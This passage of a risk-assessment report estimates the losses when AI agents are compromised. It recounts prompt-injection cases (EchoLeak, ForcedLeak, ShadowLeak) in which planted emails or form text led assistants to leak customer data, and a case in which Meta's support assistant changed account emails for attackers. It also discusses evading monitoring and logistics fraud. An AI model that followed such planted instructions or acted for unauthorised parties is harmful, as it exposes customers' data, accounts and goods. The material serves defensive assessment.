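An outsider can also reach customer data by steering an agent that reads it. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 against two widely used products.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot might follow later, when the employee asked it an ordinary work question. The outsider needed no account at the company, and the employee did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could read whatever emails and files the employee could.

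Copilot could not send email by itself, but data could still leave because the program that displayed Copilot's answer automatically made a web request that could carry confidential text. A list of the agent's tools would not have shown this route. If the distributor stopped its agent from sending email, it would still have to check what the surrounding software does with the agent's answers.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is fair in that it worked on a product in use, but it was a demonstration, not a theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while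 the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Neither score measures how much a particular company stood to lose, which depended on how many files each employee could open.

Microsoft's repair included removing certain links and images from outside messages before Copilot processes them. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also gave companies options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. This restores a boundary between Copilot and outside messages, but it also prevents Copilot from summarising a complaint that a customer sends by email.

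ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work on a company's CRM. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how researchers at Noma Security put instructions into a web form meant for sales enquiries. The form saved the enquiry in the CRM, and nothing happened until an employee asked the agent to process it. The agent then gathered CRM data and sent it to an outside server. In the demonstration, the researchers asked for email addresses.

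Salesforce had a list of trusted web addresses to limit where data could go. One address had expired, so an attacker could have registered it and received the data there. The limit was outside the model, as it should be, but it failed because nobody had kept the list current.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025, the main repair to 8 September and publication to 25 September. Salesforce recovered the expired address and began to block agents from sending their output to untrusted addresses. This repair works even if the model still obeys a stranger's instructions. SecurityWeek describes a theft that could have happened and mentions no victim. But The Hacker News (2025) passed on advice to search existing enquiries for suspicious instructions, so a company that used the form had reason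 to check whether anyone had tried.

In both cases the hostile text could lie unnoticed until an employee made a routine request, and anyone reading the log afterwards would find that request just before the leak. A third flaw, ShadowLeak, could leave even less evidence. It affected a ChatGPT research agent connected to users' Gmail accounts. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the outgoing request came from the agent's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and it too has no publicly known victims.

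### How quickly the distributor could lose its records

The distributor's agent reads email from strangers, reads customer records and sends email, which together make leaks like these possible. If its customer database returns up to 100 records per request and accepts ten requests a second, an attacker with the agent's credentials could read 1,000 records a second, and all 400,000 in six minutes and 40 seconds.

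These invented figures are modest. Nudge Security mentions in its account of the Klue thefts that Salesforce allows up to 2,000 records per request. At that size and ten requests a second, retrieving the distributor's whole database would take 20 seconds.

An attacker who could only steer the agent's tool calls would be slower, because the model has to produce each request. The table assumes it produces one every five seconds. The table also shows the effect of a cap of 500 records a day, though the distributor has no such cap.

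| How the attacker reads the records | Rate | Time to read all 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With the credentials, ten requests a second | 1,000 a second | 400 seconds |
| Through the agent, one request every five seconds | 20 a second | About five and a half hours |
| Either way, with a cap of 500 records a day | 500 a day | 800 days |

Without the cap, an attacker with the credentials would take every record, whether the distributor noticed the theft after ten minutes or three days. With the cap, a three-day compromise exposes at most 1,500 records, fewer than four in every thousand.

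The 1,500 figure depends on how the database counts records. If the counter resets at midnight, a compromise that runs from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday spans four calendar days, and the attacker could take 2,000 records. Counting over a rolling 24-hour window avoids this. As with the payment limit, the receiving system, here the database, must do the counting.

A cap also doesn't limit which records an attacker takes. The 1,500 records might belong to the distributor's largest customers, so the loss could be well above what their share of the database suggests. The cap has to be high enough for legitimate work, too. If the agent normally looks up one record for each customer who writes in, a cap of 500 a day will block legitimate lookups on any day when more than 500 customers write.

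Customer data may also exist outside the database, where it does not count toward the cap. The agent's own logs, for example, may contain the records it has read. NIST's *CVE-2026-55583 Detail* describes a flaw in Twenty, an open-source CRM, whose tool for monitoring AI agents failed to keep workspaces separate. The software accepted a reference to an item in another workspace without properly checking whether the user had a right to it. If the distributor keeps a year of its agent's logs in one place, anyone who can open them may be able to read a year of customer records.

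### Account changes at Meta

A better-known case from 2026 involved an AI agent that could change accounts. Meta had set up its AI support assistant to help locked-out Instagram users. On 31 May, word spread on Telegram that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account on request (Krebs on Security, 2026). Attackers could then reset the password and take over the account. They briefly put pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

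The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that the assistant made the requested change without checking who was asking. The attackers had only the lowest degree of control, the ability to put text in front of the agent, and they asked for something that was part of its job. They did not need to hide instructions in a document or steal a credential. The assistant was a confused deputy, because it used Meta's authority over accounts on behalf of people who had no authority over them.

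It is unclear from the public reports whether Meta had instructed the assistant to check identities. This does not affect an assessment of reach, because the system that stores the accounts accepted a new address without proof of ownership. A map that follows David C's rule would therefore have included every account the assistant could edit.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts, according to Privacy Guides' *Meta’s AI Support Agent Used by Hackers to Take Over Instagram Accounts* (2026). The Next Web reported that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the problem fixed.

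An email address is among the easiest things to restore, yet some victims had trouble getting their accounts back. *AI Security Incident Case*, from the security vendor NSFOCUS, reports that some could not reach a human because the assistant had become the only support channel. Other losses quickly became hard to reverse. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes short usernames that changed hands within minutes and went on sale on Telegram, where such names can sell for six figures. A company's ability to reverse account changes therefore depends partly on whether customers can report them without going through the agent that made them. The distributor's agent answers customers' email, so a customer whose delivery address had changed might complain to the compromised agent.

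### Permissions checked once

Meta's assistant was supposed to change accounts, but an agent meant only to look things up can gain the same power without anyone deciding to grant it. This happens to the customer-support agent in the scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The company added a scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and permission decisions stored at start-up let an attacker who controls that component manage accounts. The company's risk grows from disclosure to altered accounts and lost money.

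Stored permission decisions also weaken the company's response to a compromised agent. If a system checks the agent's right to edit accounts at eight o'clock and a manager withdraws that right at noon, the system may keep allowing edits until someone restarts it. The agencies call this a stale "allow" decision and recommend that sensitive functions check permission for every request.

Checking before each change that the agent's service account may edit customer accounts will not stop an account takeover, because the service account has that permission. The Meta takeovers would have passed such a check. The system also needs evidence that the customer account's owner wants the change, for example a code sent to the address already on file, which the customer enters on a page the agent does not control. The system should also notify the old address, since its owner is the person most likely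 to object.

### Messages in the company's name

The third power does the most harm when combined with the first. A stranger can already send the distributor's customers a false invoice, but has to use an unfamiliar address and guess what they bought. The compromised agent could send one from the distributor's real address that correctly names last week's order. Cloudflare expected the Drift attacker to use the stolen data for this kind of targeted attack on customers, though the attacker didn't control a Cloudflare mailbox and would have had to imitate the company. The customers would lose the money, so the distributor's accounts might show no loss until customers complained.

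A rule about the order of the agent's actions would do little to prevent this, because the distributor's agent normally reads a record and then writes an email for every customer who asks about a parcel. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an attacker who makes an agent use its tools in a harmful sequence and one who changes what goes into a tool, such as the recipient of an email. The system it describes learns normal sequences and inputs during a trial period and enforces both afterwards. For the distributor's agent, the recipient is a better sign of an attack than the sequence. If the mail system let the agent send a customer's details only to the email address on that customer's record, an attacker could not use the agent's email to collect the records.

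Whether that rule works depends on what else the agent can do. The distributor's agent can edit customers' delivery addresses but not their email addresses, so the rule would work. If an engineer later let the agent update email addresses to save the staff some typing, an attacker could have it change a customer's address first, and the rule would then allow the record to be sent there. The rule also would not stop false invoices, because those go to the right customers.

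After such messages, the distributor would have to warn customers who had reason to doubt its emails. Cloudflare notified its customers by email and by a banner in their account dashboards. The distributor could similarly telephone its larger customers as well as email them, if it had kept their numbers where the agent could not edit them.

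## Orders, stock and shipments

When the distributor's agent changes a delivery address, the warehouse sends the goods to the new address. An attacker who controls a logistics system therefore has some control over physical goods. People still have to load, drive and store those goods, which slows many attacks. But the harm is also hard to undo, because a company can't restore missing stock from a backup.

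### What logistics agents control

Freight and software companies already describe agents with wide powers over goods. C.H. Robinson (2026), which arranges transport for 75,000 customers, reports that its hundreds of agents process orders in 90 seconds, make appointments at 42,000 locations, secure trucks, and handle documents and invoices. SAP (2026), a maker of business software, announced more than 60 supply-chain agents and plans warehouse agents that validate records of incoming goods. It also describes pilot projects in which agents place orders automatically when a company has to move critical stock. These are sales descriptions, and SAP stresses that people stay in control, so a particular company's agent may have fewer permissions.

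An attacker could use each power over logistics differently, and often needs help on the ground.

| Power | What an attacker could do with it | Physical help the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Create or cancel orders | Order goods on a real customer's account, or stop deliveries | Someone to receive the goods, but nobody for a cancellation |
| Change delivery addresses | Divert goods, or scatter them | Someone to receive diverted goods, but nobody to scatter them |
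| Book carriers | Give a load to a dishonest carrier, or leave it without a truck | A truck and driver for a theft |
| Read or issue release codes | Let an accomplice collect a shipping container before its owner does | A driver who can get through the terminal gate |
| Change stock levels | Hide a theft, or mislead the staff or software that buys stock | None for misleading purchasing |
| Change customs data | Make smuggled goods look like ordinary cargo | People to load the goods and retrieve them |

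The invented distributor's agent has only the power to change delivery addresses.

A brief search of the web and research papers in December 2026 found no documented hijackings of logistics agents, though it did not cover news archives. The nearest case is in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), which describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which hidden text on websites led agents to make unauthorised payments. The Maritime Executive's *AI Contributes to Surge in Cargo Theft and Freight Fraud* (2026) covers AI as an aid to freight crime, not hijacked agents. Laboratory evidence is also thin. According to NIST, the *AgentDojo* tests cover office work, travel, Slack and banking, but not logistics.

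The lack of cases might mean that few agents have these powers yet, or that companies have not noticed or disclosed the attacks. Either way, the best evidence of how useful this access would be to an attacker comes from attacks on ordinary logistics software.

### Release codes at the port of Antwerp

Drug traffickers have paid for access to container systems for more than a decade. The first well-known case at Antwerp probably began in June 2011 and lasted about two years, according to the BBC's *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack*. Traffickers hid cocaine and heroin in containers of timber and bananas from South America. Their hackers broke into the networks of at least two companies at the port and obtained the containers' locations and security details, so that the traffickers' drivers could collect them before the owners arrived. ASIS International's *Hackers Turn to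 Cargo Crime* (2014) reports that the hackers also altered data to make the cargo inconspicuous. Port workers first became suspicious when whole containers disappeared.

A second case, from Antwerp in 2020 and 2021, gives a better idea of prices. According to OCCRP's *Inside Job*, an investigation by a network of journalists, a shipping company assigns each container a code once someone has paid for its transport. A driver needs the code, along with other documents, to collect the container. Criminals have paid between €20,000 and €300,000 for such codes, according to an internal Europol report that OCCRP cites. In the Antwerp case, someone offered a clerk €10,000 to put a USB stick into a work computer. The malware on it let a Dutch hacker into the terminal's container software, where, according to a forensic report, he could have generated codes himself. He still had access seven months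 later. Paganini (2026) reports in *Dutch court convicts hacker who exploited port networks for drug trafficking* that in January 2026 a Dutch appeals court reduced his sentence from ten years to seven because the appeal had taken so long.

Neither case involved a language model, but the prices also apply to an agent that can read release codes, because a code is worth the same to a trafficker wherever it comes from. OCCRP reports that as many as 10,000 people at a single shipping company can see the codes, and that criminals bribe and threaten them. An agent with the same access would be another target, and criminals might be able to manipulate it without finding a corrupt employee. An assessor who valued this access by the lawful cargo would underestimate it, since the code that releases a container of plants may be worth more than the container.

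A company that looks only for lost goods may miss smuggling, because some drivers remove the drugs and then deliver the container to its rightful importer.

Physical checks can reveal cargo that false data hides. In February 2020, police in Costa Rica found 3.8 tonnes of cocaine in a container of plants because its weight did not match the declared figure. The same hacker had recommended that shipper to his client, saying that the port of Rotterdam rarely scanned its containers. A weight check would be less reliable if a compromised agent could edit the declared figure.

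Antwerp has since stopped relying on codes. Port of Antwerp-Bruges' *Certified Pick up rolled out in Antwerp* describes a system that releases containers based on identity, and Port of Antwerp (2021) explains that terminals check a port pass and a finger scan. Reading a code is no longer enough to collect a container. But shipping companies still have to grant their customers the right of release through the system. If a company let an agent pass that right on, an attacker might use the agent to transfer the right to an accomplice with a genuine pass.

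### Freight theft through hijacked carriers

Thieves in North America steal ordinary freight by taking over trucking companies' computers and accounts. *Remote access, real cargo*, a November 2025 report by the security company Proofpoint, counted nearly two dozen such campaigns in two months. The thieves trick carriers, or the brokers who match cargo with trucks, into installing remote-control software on their computers. The thieves then bid on real loads in a genuine carrier's name.

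The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging*, an April 2026 alert, describes how the thieves next pass the load to drivers who may not know about the scheme, and change its destination. Complicit drivers then take the goods away for resale. The carrier may learn of the theft only when a broker asks about a missing load.

The FBI puts losses from cargo theft in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. The average theft was worth $273,990. These figures include thefts that involved no computers. The total is also uncertain. Proofpoint repeats an insurance-industry estimate of $34 billion a year, about 47 times the FBI's figure, so the two estimates almost certainly measure different things.

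An attacker who controlled an agent that books carriers could give loads directly to an accomplice. An uncompromised agent could also lose a load by accepting a bid from a hijacked carrier, because the bid comes from a real company with a real record. A company that makes its agent harder to compromise would still need to check who is collecting the goods.

The FBI recommends verifying pickups through a second channel, but an attacker may be able to intercept a phone call. Proofpoint cites a Reddit post about an attacker who deleted a carrier's bookings, blocked notifications to its dispatcher and added a device to the dispatcher's phone extension, so anyone who called the carrier's genuine number might have reached the thief. This is one unverified account, though Proofpoint found that it closely matched the campaigns it was tracking. Checking the driver and truck at the loading dock is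 safer because it does not depend on the carrier's phones or computers.

### How much thieves could take from the distributor

The invented distributor ships 300 orders a day, each worth $2,000. Its agent can change the delivery address on every one of them, so a single day's compromise exposes $600,000 of goods. But the thieves have to receive, move and sell whatever they divert. Suppose they can handle 20 consignments a day:

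- Goods exposed: 300 × $2,000 = $600,000 a day
- Goods stolen: 20 × $2,000 = $40,000 a day

The thieves' vans and storage space limit the theft to less than 7% of the goods exposed. If customers did not complain for three days, the thieves could take goods worth $120,000. Faster computers would not help them take more, though they might help thieves copy more customer records.

The figure of 20 is the weakest part of this estimate. The distributor cannot know how many people a gang has, and a gang with a rented warehouse could receive far more than 20 orders. Sending 300 orders to one building would make the diversion easier to notice, but only if someone at the distributor or its carrier looks for repeated addresses. The $40,000 total also depends on every order being worth $2,000. If that were only an average, the thieves would choose the largest orders, and 20 of those might be worth several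 times as much.

Physical handling also gives the distributor time to respond. Until the truck leaves, correcting the address on the order and the parcel's label prevents the theft. While the parcel is on the road, the carrier may still stop it. After delivery, the distributor has little chance of recovering the goods, and no one can freeze them as a bank can freeze money. Proofpoint expects that thieves mostly sell stolen cargo online or ship it overseas. The most useful time to check for changed addresses is therefore just before loading, when all the goods can still be saved.

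### Stoppages

An attacker who only wants to stop the distributor's business could disrupt all 300 orders a day by replacing every customer's address with a wrong one, which takes no vans or accomplices. The goods would go to the wrong places unless the warehouse noticed, in which case it would have to hold every order until someone worked out which addresses were right. Either way, the attack would affect $600,000 of orders a day, 15 times the value the thieves could steal.

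Most of the goods would stay in the warehouse or come back, so the distributor would lose less than $600,000. It would lose money on return freight, spoiled or late goods, and customers who bought elsewhere. An attacker could still profit by demanding payment to end the disruption. The FBI describes a smaller version of this, in which thieves posing as a carrier demand a ransom for a load's location.

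The shipping company Maersk suffered a much larger stoppage in June 2017, when malware called NotPetya spread worldwide. The attack suspended operations at Maersk's port terminals and hindered its container shipping, according to FreightWaves. The site's article *Maersk* reports that the company lost 70,000 TEU of volume over two weeks (a TEU is the space of one 20-foot container) and at first put the damage at $200 million to $300 million. The company later estimated $250 million to $300 million, according to Shipping Position. Maersk said that no data went to third parties, so the attackers caused this loss without taking goods or information.

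NotPetya, also a past incident, damaged computers throughout the company, which the distributor's agent could not do. An agent can fill the records with false instructions and cause a stoppage while every computer keeps working. Recovery might then be faster if the company has a clean copy of the records that the agent cannot change. The distributor could use the previous night's addresses to correct its database in an hour, but it would still have to retrieve the parcels already on trucks.

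Clearing the backlog takes longer than the stoppage itself. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, studied ship arrivals at ports that typhoons had disrupted. Among the 488 disruptions in which the port later made up half of its lost ship calls, the backlog typically took four times as long to clear as the closure had lasted. The reason is that new cargo keeps arriving, so a port can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity. If a port normally handles μ units a day and needs m times the length of the closure to recover, its maximum output is

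μ(1 + 1/m)

Suppose the distributor's warehouse has the same proportion of spare capacity. With μ = 300 and m = 4, it can ship at most 375 orders a day, or 75 more than usual. A three-day stoppage leaves 900 orders waiting, which take 900 ÷ 75 = 12 days to clear. A warehouse that can add a night shift would recover sooner than a port with a fixed number of cranes. A warehouse that already works at full capacity would never catch up without outside help.

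### False stock figures

An attacker can also harm a company by making it buy too much or too little. The attacker needs no accomplices, and the result may look like an ordinary forecasting error. The distributor's agent cannot edit stock or sales figures, but agents that manage restocking may be able to.

Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, simulated such an attack on a supermarket that uses past sales to decide how much of a product to stock for a weekend. The supermarket monitors its forecasting model by comparing it with an alternative. Each day it calculates Hₜ, the probability its own model gave to that day's sales divided by the probability the alternative gave. It then updates a running score:

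Vₜ = Hₜ × min(1, Vₜ₋₁)

A value of H below 1 means the alternative predicted better. The values from several such days in a row multiply together, so V can fall sharply even if no single day looks strange. The supermarket investigates when V drops below a set threshold.

With the true sales figures, the best stock level was 136 units. The simulated attacker falsified three weeks of sales and lowered it to 116, about 15% less, without triggering the monitor. The false figures made weekend demand appear to decline gradually, and the model adapted. Naveiro also looked for the smallest changes that would produce the same result, but the monitor would have caught those. The simulation makes the strong assumption that the attacker knows the supermarket's model, its data and how it makes decisions. This is reasonable for a worst case in which an insider or a compromised agent can see all three.

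An attacker may not need to change any figures to do harm if a language model places the orders. Joo and colleagues warned agents in a simulated four-company supply chain that a typhoon might close a port. The agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a benchmark chain that bought only enough to cover the expected shortage. The warning raised the chain's average costs with each of the four models tested, and the increase was statistically significant for two. These warnings gave accurate probabilities. A false warning could plausibly do at least as much harm, and an attacker might need only an email to deliver it.

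The damage can spread to suppliers through the *bullwhip effect*, in which small changes in customers' demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) finds that agents based on language models can vary their orders even when demand stays the same. A buyer who sees a strange order may therefore have trouble telling an attack from the agent's normal behaviour.

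Counting the goods on the shelves gives a company evidence that the agent cannot edit. If someone has understated sales, the shelves will hold less than the records show. But Naveiro's attacker needed only three weeks, so a company that counts its stock once a month might find the discrepancy after it had placed the order.

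## Estimating the size of the loss

A map of reach can show the distributor that an attacker could divert its payments, but not whether the theft would cost $10,000 or $10 million. Five quantities are enough for a rough estimate, and the distributor can look up or test most of them.

### The basic estimate

For one kind of harmful action, the loss if an attacker controls the agent is roughly

min(v × a × t, C) × (1 − ρ)

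Here v is the value lost per action, a is the number of actions per hour, and t is the detection time in hours. C is the most that an *external limit* lets through in that time. An external limit is a restriction that still holds when the agent is hostile, because a system outside the model and its runtime enforces it. The smaller of v × a × t and C is the *blast radius* in money, the amount that one compromise exposes. The last term subtracts ρ, the share the company recovers.

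The estimate should use the largest value per action that the receiving system accepts, because the attacker chooses the amount. For the distributor's payments, this is $20,000, although a typical payment is $4,000.

The company can measure actions per hour on a copy of the payment system. If the agent makes one request every five seconds, as in the customer records example, it can reach the daily limit of 50 payments in 250 seconds. Its speed then has little effect on that day's loss, and stopping it after an hour would not prevent any of that day's payments.

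C includes only limits that the attacker can't bypass or raise. If the attacker holds the credentials, that excludes a count kept in the payment tool's own code. With no limit on the number of payments, sending $20,000 every five seconds would total $14.4 million an hour, so the real cap would be the balance in the distributor's bank account.

Recovery depends on the type of payment and on how soon someone calls the bank. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats recovery as the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the distributor has a 50% chance of noticing a theft before the money leaves the receiving account, and the bank then has a 60% chance of returning it, the recovery rate ρ is 30%. Faster detection therefore reduces the loss by both shortening t and raising ρ.

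The assessor should repeat the calculation for each kind of harm. If the thieves can handle 20 parcels a day, as assumed earlier, three days of diverted parcels would add $120,000 to the distributor's loss. The formula works less well for customer records, because an attacker with the credentials could copy all 400,000 in under seven minutes, after which slower detection would not increase the number lost. Putting a dollar value on each record would also be largely guesswork, so it is clearer to report the number of records separately.

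### Detection time

Detection time covers noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is, and stopping it. The last two steps can take longer than the first. At Binance, the transfers continued for nearly four hours despite an internal alert.

The three days assumed for the distributor look optimistic compared with figures for ordinary intrusions. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before anyone detects it, rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of the network that lack standard monitoring. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. IBM's figure is higher partly because it includes containment, and partly because a few very long breaches pull up an average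 but not a median. Neither figure is specific to agents or to stolen payments, which unpaid suppliers might expose sooner.

A longer breach does not always cost proportionally more. In IBM's data, breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, only 31% more than the $4.32 million average for shorter ones. One likely reason is that intruders often take the most valuable data early, as the Cloudflare attacker did once the copying began. The companies in the two groups may also differ in size or industry. The formula assumes that loss grows steadily with time, which fits thefts spread out by a daily limit but fits data theft poorly.

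Agents make detection harder because they act under an identity that the company trusts. In the log, a fraudulent payment looks the same as an honest one, with the usual service account paying a known supplier during office hours. Both pass the permission check, since a manipulated agent can stay within its permissions, as Muruaga notes. Much security monitoring looks for departures from routine, such as an unfamiliar account or a login from a new country, so it might detect a thief using stolen credentials but probably not one steering the agent. The problem is older than agents. Mandiant found that espionage groups and insiders avoided detection by using functions already built into the network.

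*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes an experiment with a program that grades the harm a hijacked agent did from the record of its tool calls. To tell whether an email to an outside address was the attacker's doing or part of the user's own task, the program compares the call with the attacker's stated goal, for example by looking for the attacker's address. A researcher knows that goal from staging the attack, but it is missing from a company's own logs. Three language models graded the same episodes from a plain account of the calls and sometimes mistook a harmless outside email for part of the attack.

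The distributor could measure its detection time with a drill. A manager could arrange for the agent's account to change a test supplier's bank details and pay it small sums, then time how long the staff take to stop the agent. The drill should include amounts that look ordinary, because an attacker can steal more slowly to go unnoticed for longer. Ten false payments of $4,000 a day would take $40,000 a day, which over 75 working days would equal three days of theft at the maximum rate. If the distributor would probably take longer than 75 working days to notice the slower theft, that is the worse case. An assessor should therefore run the formula at several rates of theft, with a separate detection time for each.

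### The distributor's payments, calculated twice

The table applies these ideas to the invented distributor, once for malfunctions and once for a compromise. It assumes the agent gets one payment in 2,000 wrong, and that the payment system itself enforces both the limit on the number of payments per day and the $20,000 limit.

| | Malfunction | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a day | 50 | 50 |
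| Share that are wrong | 1 in 2,000 | All |
| Value of each wrong payment | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Lost before recovery | $100 a day | $1 million a day |
| Duration | Every working day | Three days |
| Recovered | 80% | 30% |
| Result | $20 a day, on average | $2.1 million, if it happens |

The $20 is an *expected value*, meaning the average loss per day over many days. The agent makes a wrong payment about once every 40 working days, which costs $800 after recovery, and on the other days it costs nothing. Over a year of 250 working days, this comes to about $5,000. The distributor can check that figure against its accounts and correct the error rate if it is wrong.

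The $2.1 million is a *conditional* loss, the amount the distributor would lose if an attacker gained control, used every payment and kept control for three days. The calculation doesn't estimate how often that would happen, if ever, so dividing the $2.1 million by the $5,000 cost of malfunctions would be meaningless. If the chance of such a compromise were p a year, its expected annual cost would be p × $2.1 million. That equals $5,000 when p is about 0.24%, or once in 420 years, but nothing in the table helps to decide whether p is above or below that.

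After recovery, the daily loss is $20 from malfunctions and $700,000 in a compromise, which is 35,000 times higher. Most of the difference comes from the share of wrong payments, which is 2,000 times higher in a compromise because the attacker makes every payment a theft. Larger payments account for a further factor of 5, and poorer recovery for a factor of 3.5. Making the agent ten times more accurate would save $18 a day on malfunctions but nothing in a compromise.

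The loss could exceed $2.1 million. As with the cap on customer records, a counter that resets at midnight would allow a fourth day's payments, raising the loss to $2.8 million. If the compromise lasted Mandiant's median of 14 days, or ten working days, the loss would be $7 million at the same rate of recovery. The attacker would also have used up the allowance for genuine suppliers, leaving 150 bills worth about $600,000 unpaid after three days.

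### A formula from credit risk

Banks have long combined probability and loss in one number. To find the expected loss on a loan, they multiply the probability that the borrower defaults by the share of the debt they would lose and by the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, propose an equivalent for agents:

expected harm ≈ P × S × B

P is the probability of a harmful action, S is the severity if one occurs, after allowing for recovery, and B is the blast radius. B includes permissions that the agent normally leaves unused, much as a bank counts credit that a borrower has not yet drawn. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the probability as

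P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

where h is the chance that any one step is harmful and T is the number of steps before someone reviews the work. The chance that a single step is harmless is 1 − h, so (1 − h)^T is the chance that all of them are.

For the distributor's malfunctions, h is 1 in 2,000 and T is 50 payments a day, so P is 2.47%. With $4,000 exposed and 80% recovered, the expected harm is $19.76 a day. This is slightly below the $20 in the table because P is the chance of at least one wrong payment, so a day with two or more wrong payments counts only once.

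Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling T raises the probability "super-linearly at small h", meaning that it more than doubles. Their formula gives the opposite result. At h = 0.001, P is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. This holds for any h between 0 and 1. If q is the chance that all of the first T steps are harmless, then

1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q)

The left side is the probability for 2T steps, and 1 − q is the probability for T steps. Since 1 + q is less than 2, doubling the number of steps always less than doubles the probability. When h is very small, the shortfall is tiny, so "almost proportional" would be accurate.

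Risk could grow faster than the number of steps if h rose during the work. If h were 0.001 for the first 100 steps and 0.002 for the next 100, P would reach 25.9%, about 2.7 times the figure for the first 100 steps. h could plausibly rise if the agent accumulates hostile text as it works, or if an attacker learns from each failed attempt. But the formula holds h constant and treats the steps as independent. These assumptions fit clerical slips better than hijackings, because an agent that has followed one hostile instruction may well follow the next.

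The three factors are not independent of each other either. Nagaraj and Lee observe that an attack raises the chance of harm, reduces recovery and widens the blast radius at once. Multiplying the average of each factor therefore underestimates the loss. Suppose, pessimistically, that the distributor's agent is under attack on one day in 100. On that day harm is certain, 70% of the money is lost for good, and $1 million is exposed. On the other 99 days the chance of harm is 2.5%, 20% is lost for good, and $4,000 is exposed. The true average loss is about $7,020 a day, but multiplying the three averages gives about $99.

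In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks began in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration and describe estimating real ones as an unsolved problem, so it is better established that multiplying the averages underestimates the loss than by how much.

Banks also hold capital, a reserve against losses well above the average. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, because leaked data, lost money and broken rules have no common unit and because a reserve cannot undo an irreversible act. Their argument works for the distributor's customer records but is weaker for payments. They list an irrevocable payment among their examples, but a company with enough cash can absorb a stolen payment it never recovers.

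### Scoring schemes

Companies that lack the figures for a dollar estimate often use a score instead. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published version 0.8 of its scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, in March 2026. It starts with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual measure of how serious a software flaw is. It then adds an amount for the agent's capabilities:

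AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × M) × K

F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tool access, and memory that lasts between sessions. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. M is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. K ranges from 1 for weak protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant. The flaw scores only 2.1 under CVSS, but F is 6.5, so the agent's capabilities add almost 5 points, bringing the total to 7.1. OWASP advises a company in this position to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw, which is useful advice that CVSS alone would not have produced. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains that CVSS measures fixed features of software,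 so it does not capture how easily text can hijack an agent or how the agent's abilities combine.

AIVSS is much less useful for estimating a loss. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are rated critical, and the other three high. Even the strongest protections lower a score by only a third, a cap that OWASP calls provisional. By contrast, replacing a $20,000 payment limit with a $200 one would cut the distributor's largest loss by 99%. OWASP warns that the difference between two scores does not correspond to a difference in financial loss, and it advises against averaging scores.

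The survey *Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, by Shi, Du and colleagues, scores each proposed action by taking the maximum of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how widely its effects could spread (its scope, or blast radius). One way to calculate scope is to count everything an account can reach in a graph of permissions. Taking the maximum keeps low ratings from diluting a high one. If releasing a payment rates 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the maximum is 0.9 but the average is below 0.5. The disadvantage is that an action rated 0.9 in all three categories would get the same score as this payment.

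Adding scores together can also rank an agent with many low-risk tools above one with a few high-risk tools. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each tool a weight of 0.5 for reading internal data, 2.5 for a reversible change and 5 for an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer. Under a plain sum, the distributor's six privileges would score about 16, while an agent that could only read 40 internal databases would score 20. The paper therefore limits how much the number of tools can add to the score. The weights still don't account for how tools can be combined. Changing a supplier's bank details counts as reversible, even though it lets an outsider collect the next payment.

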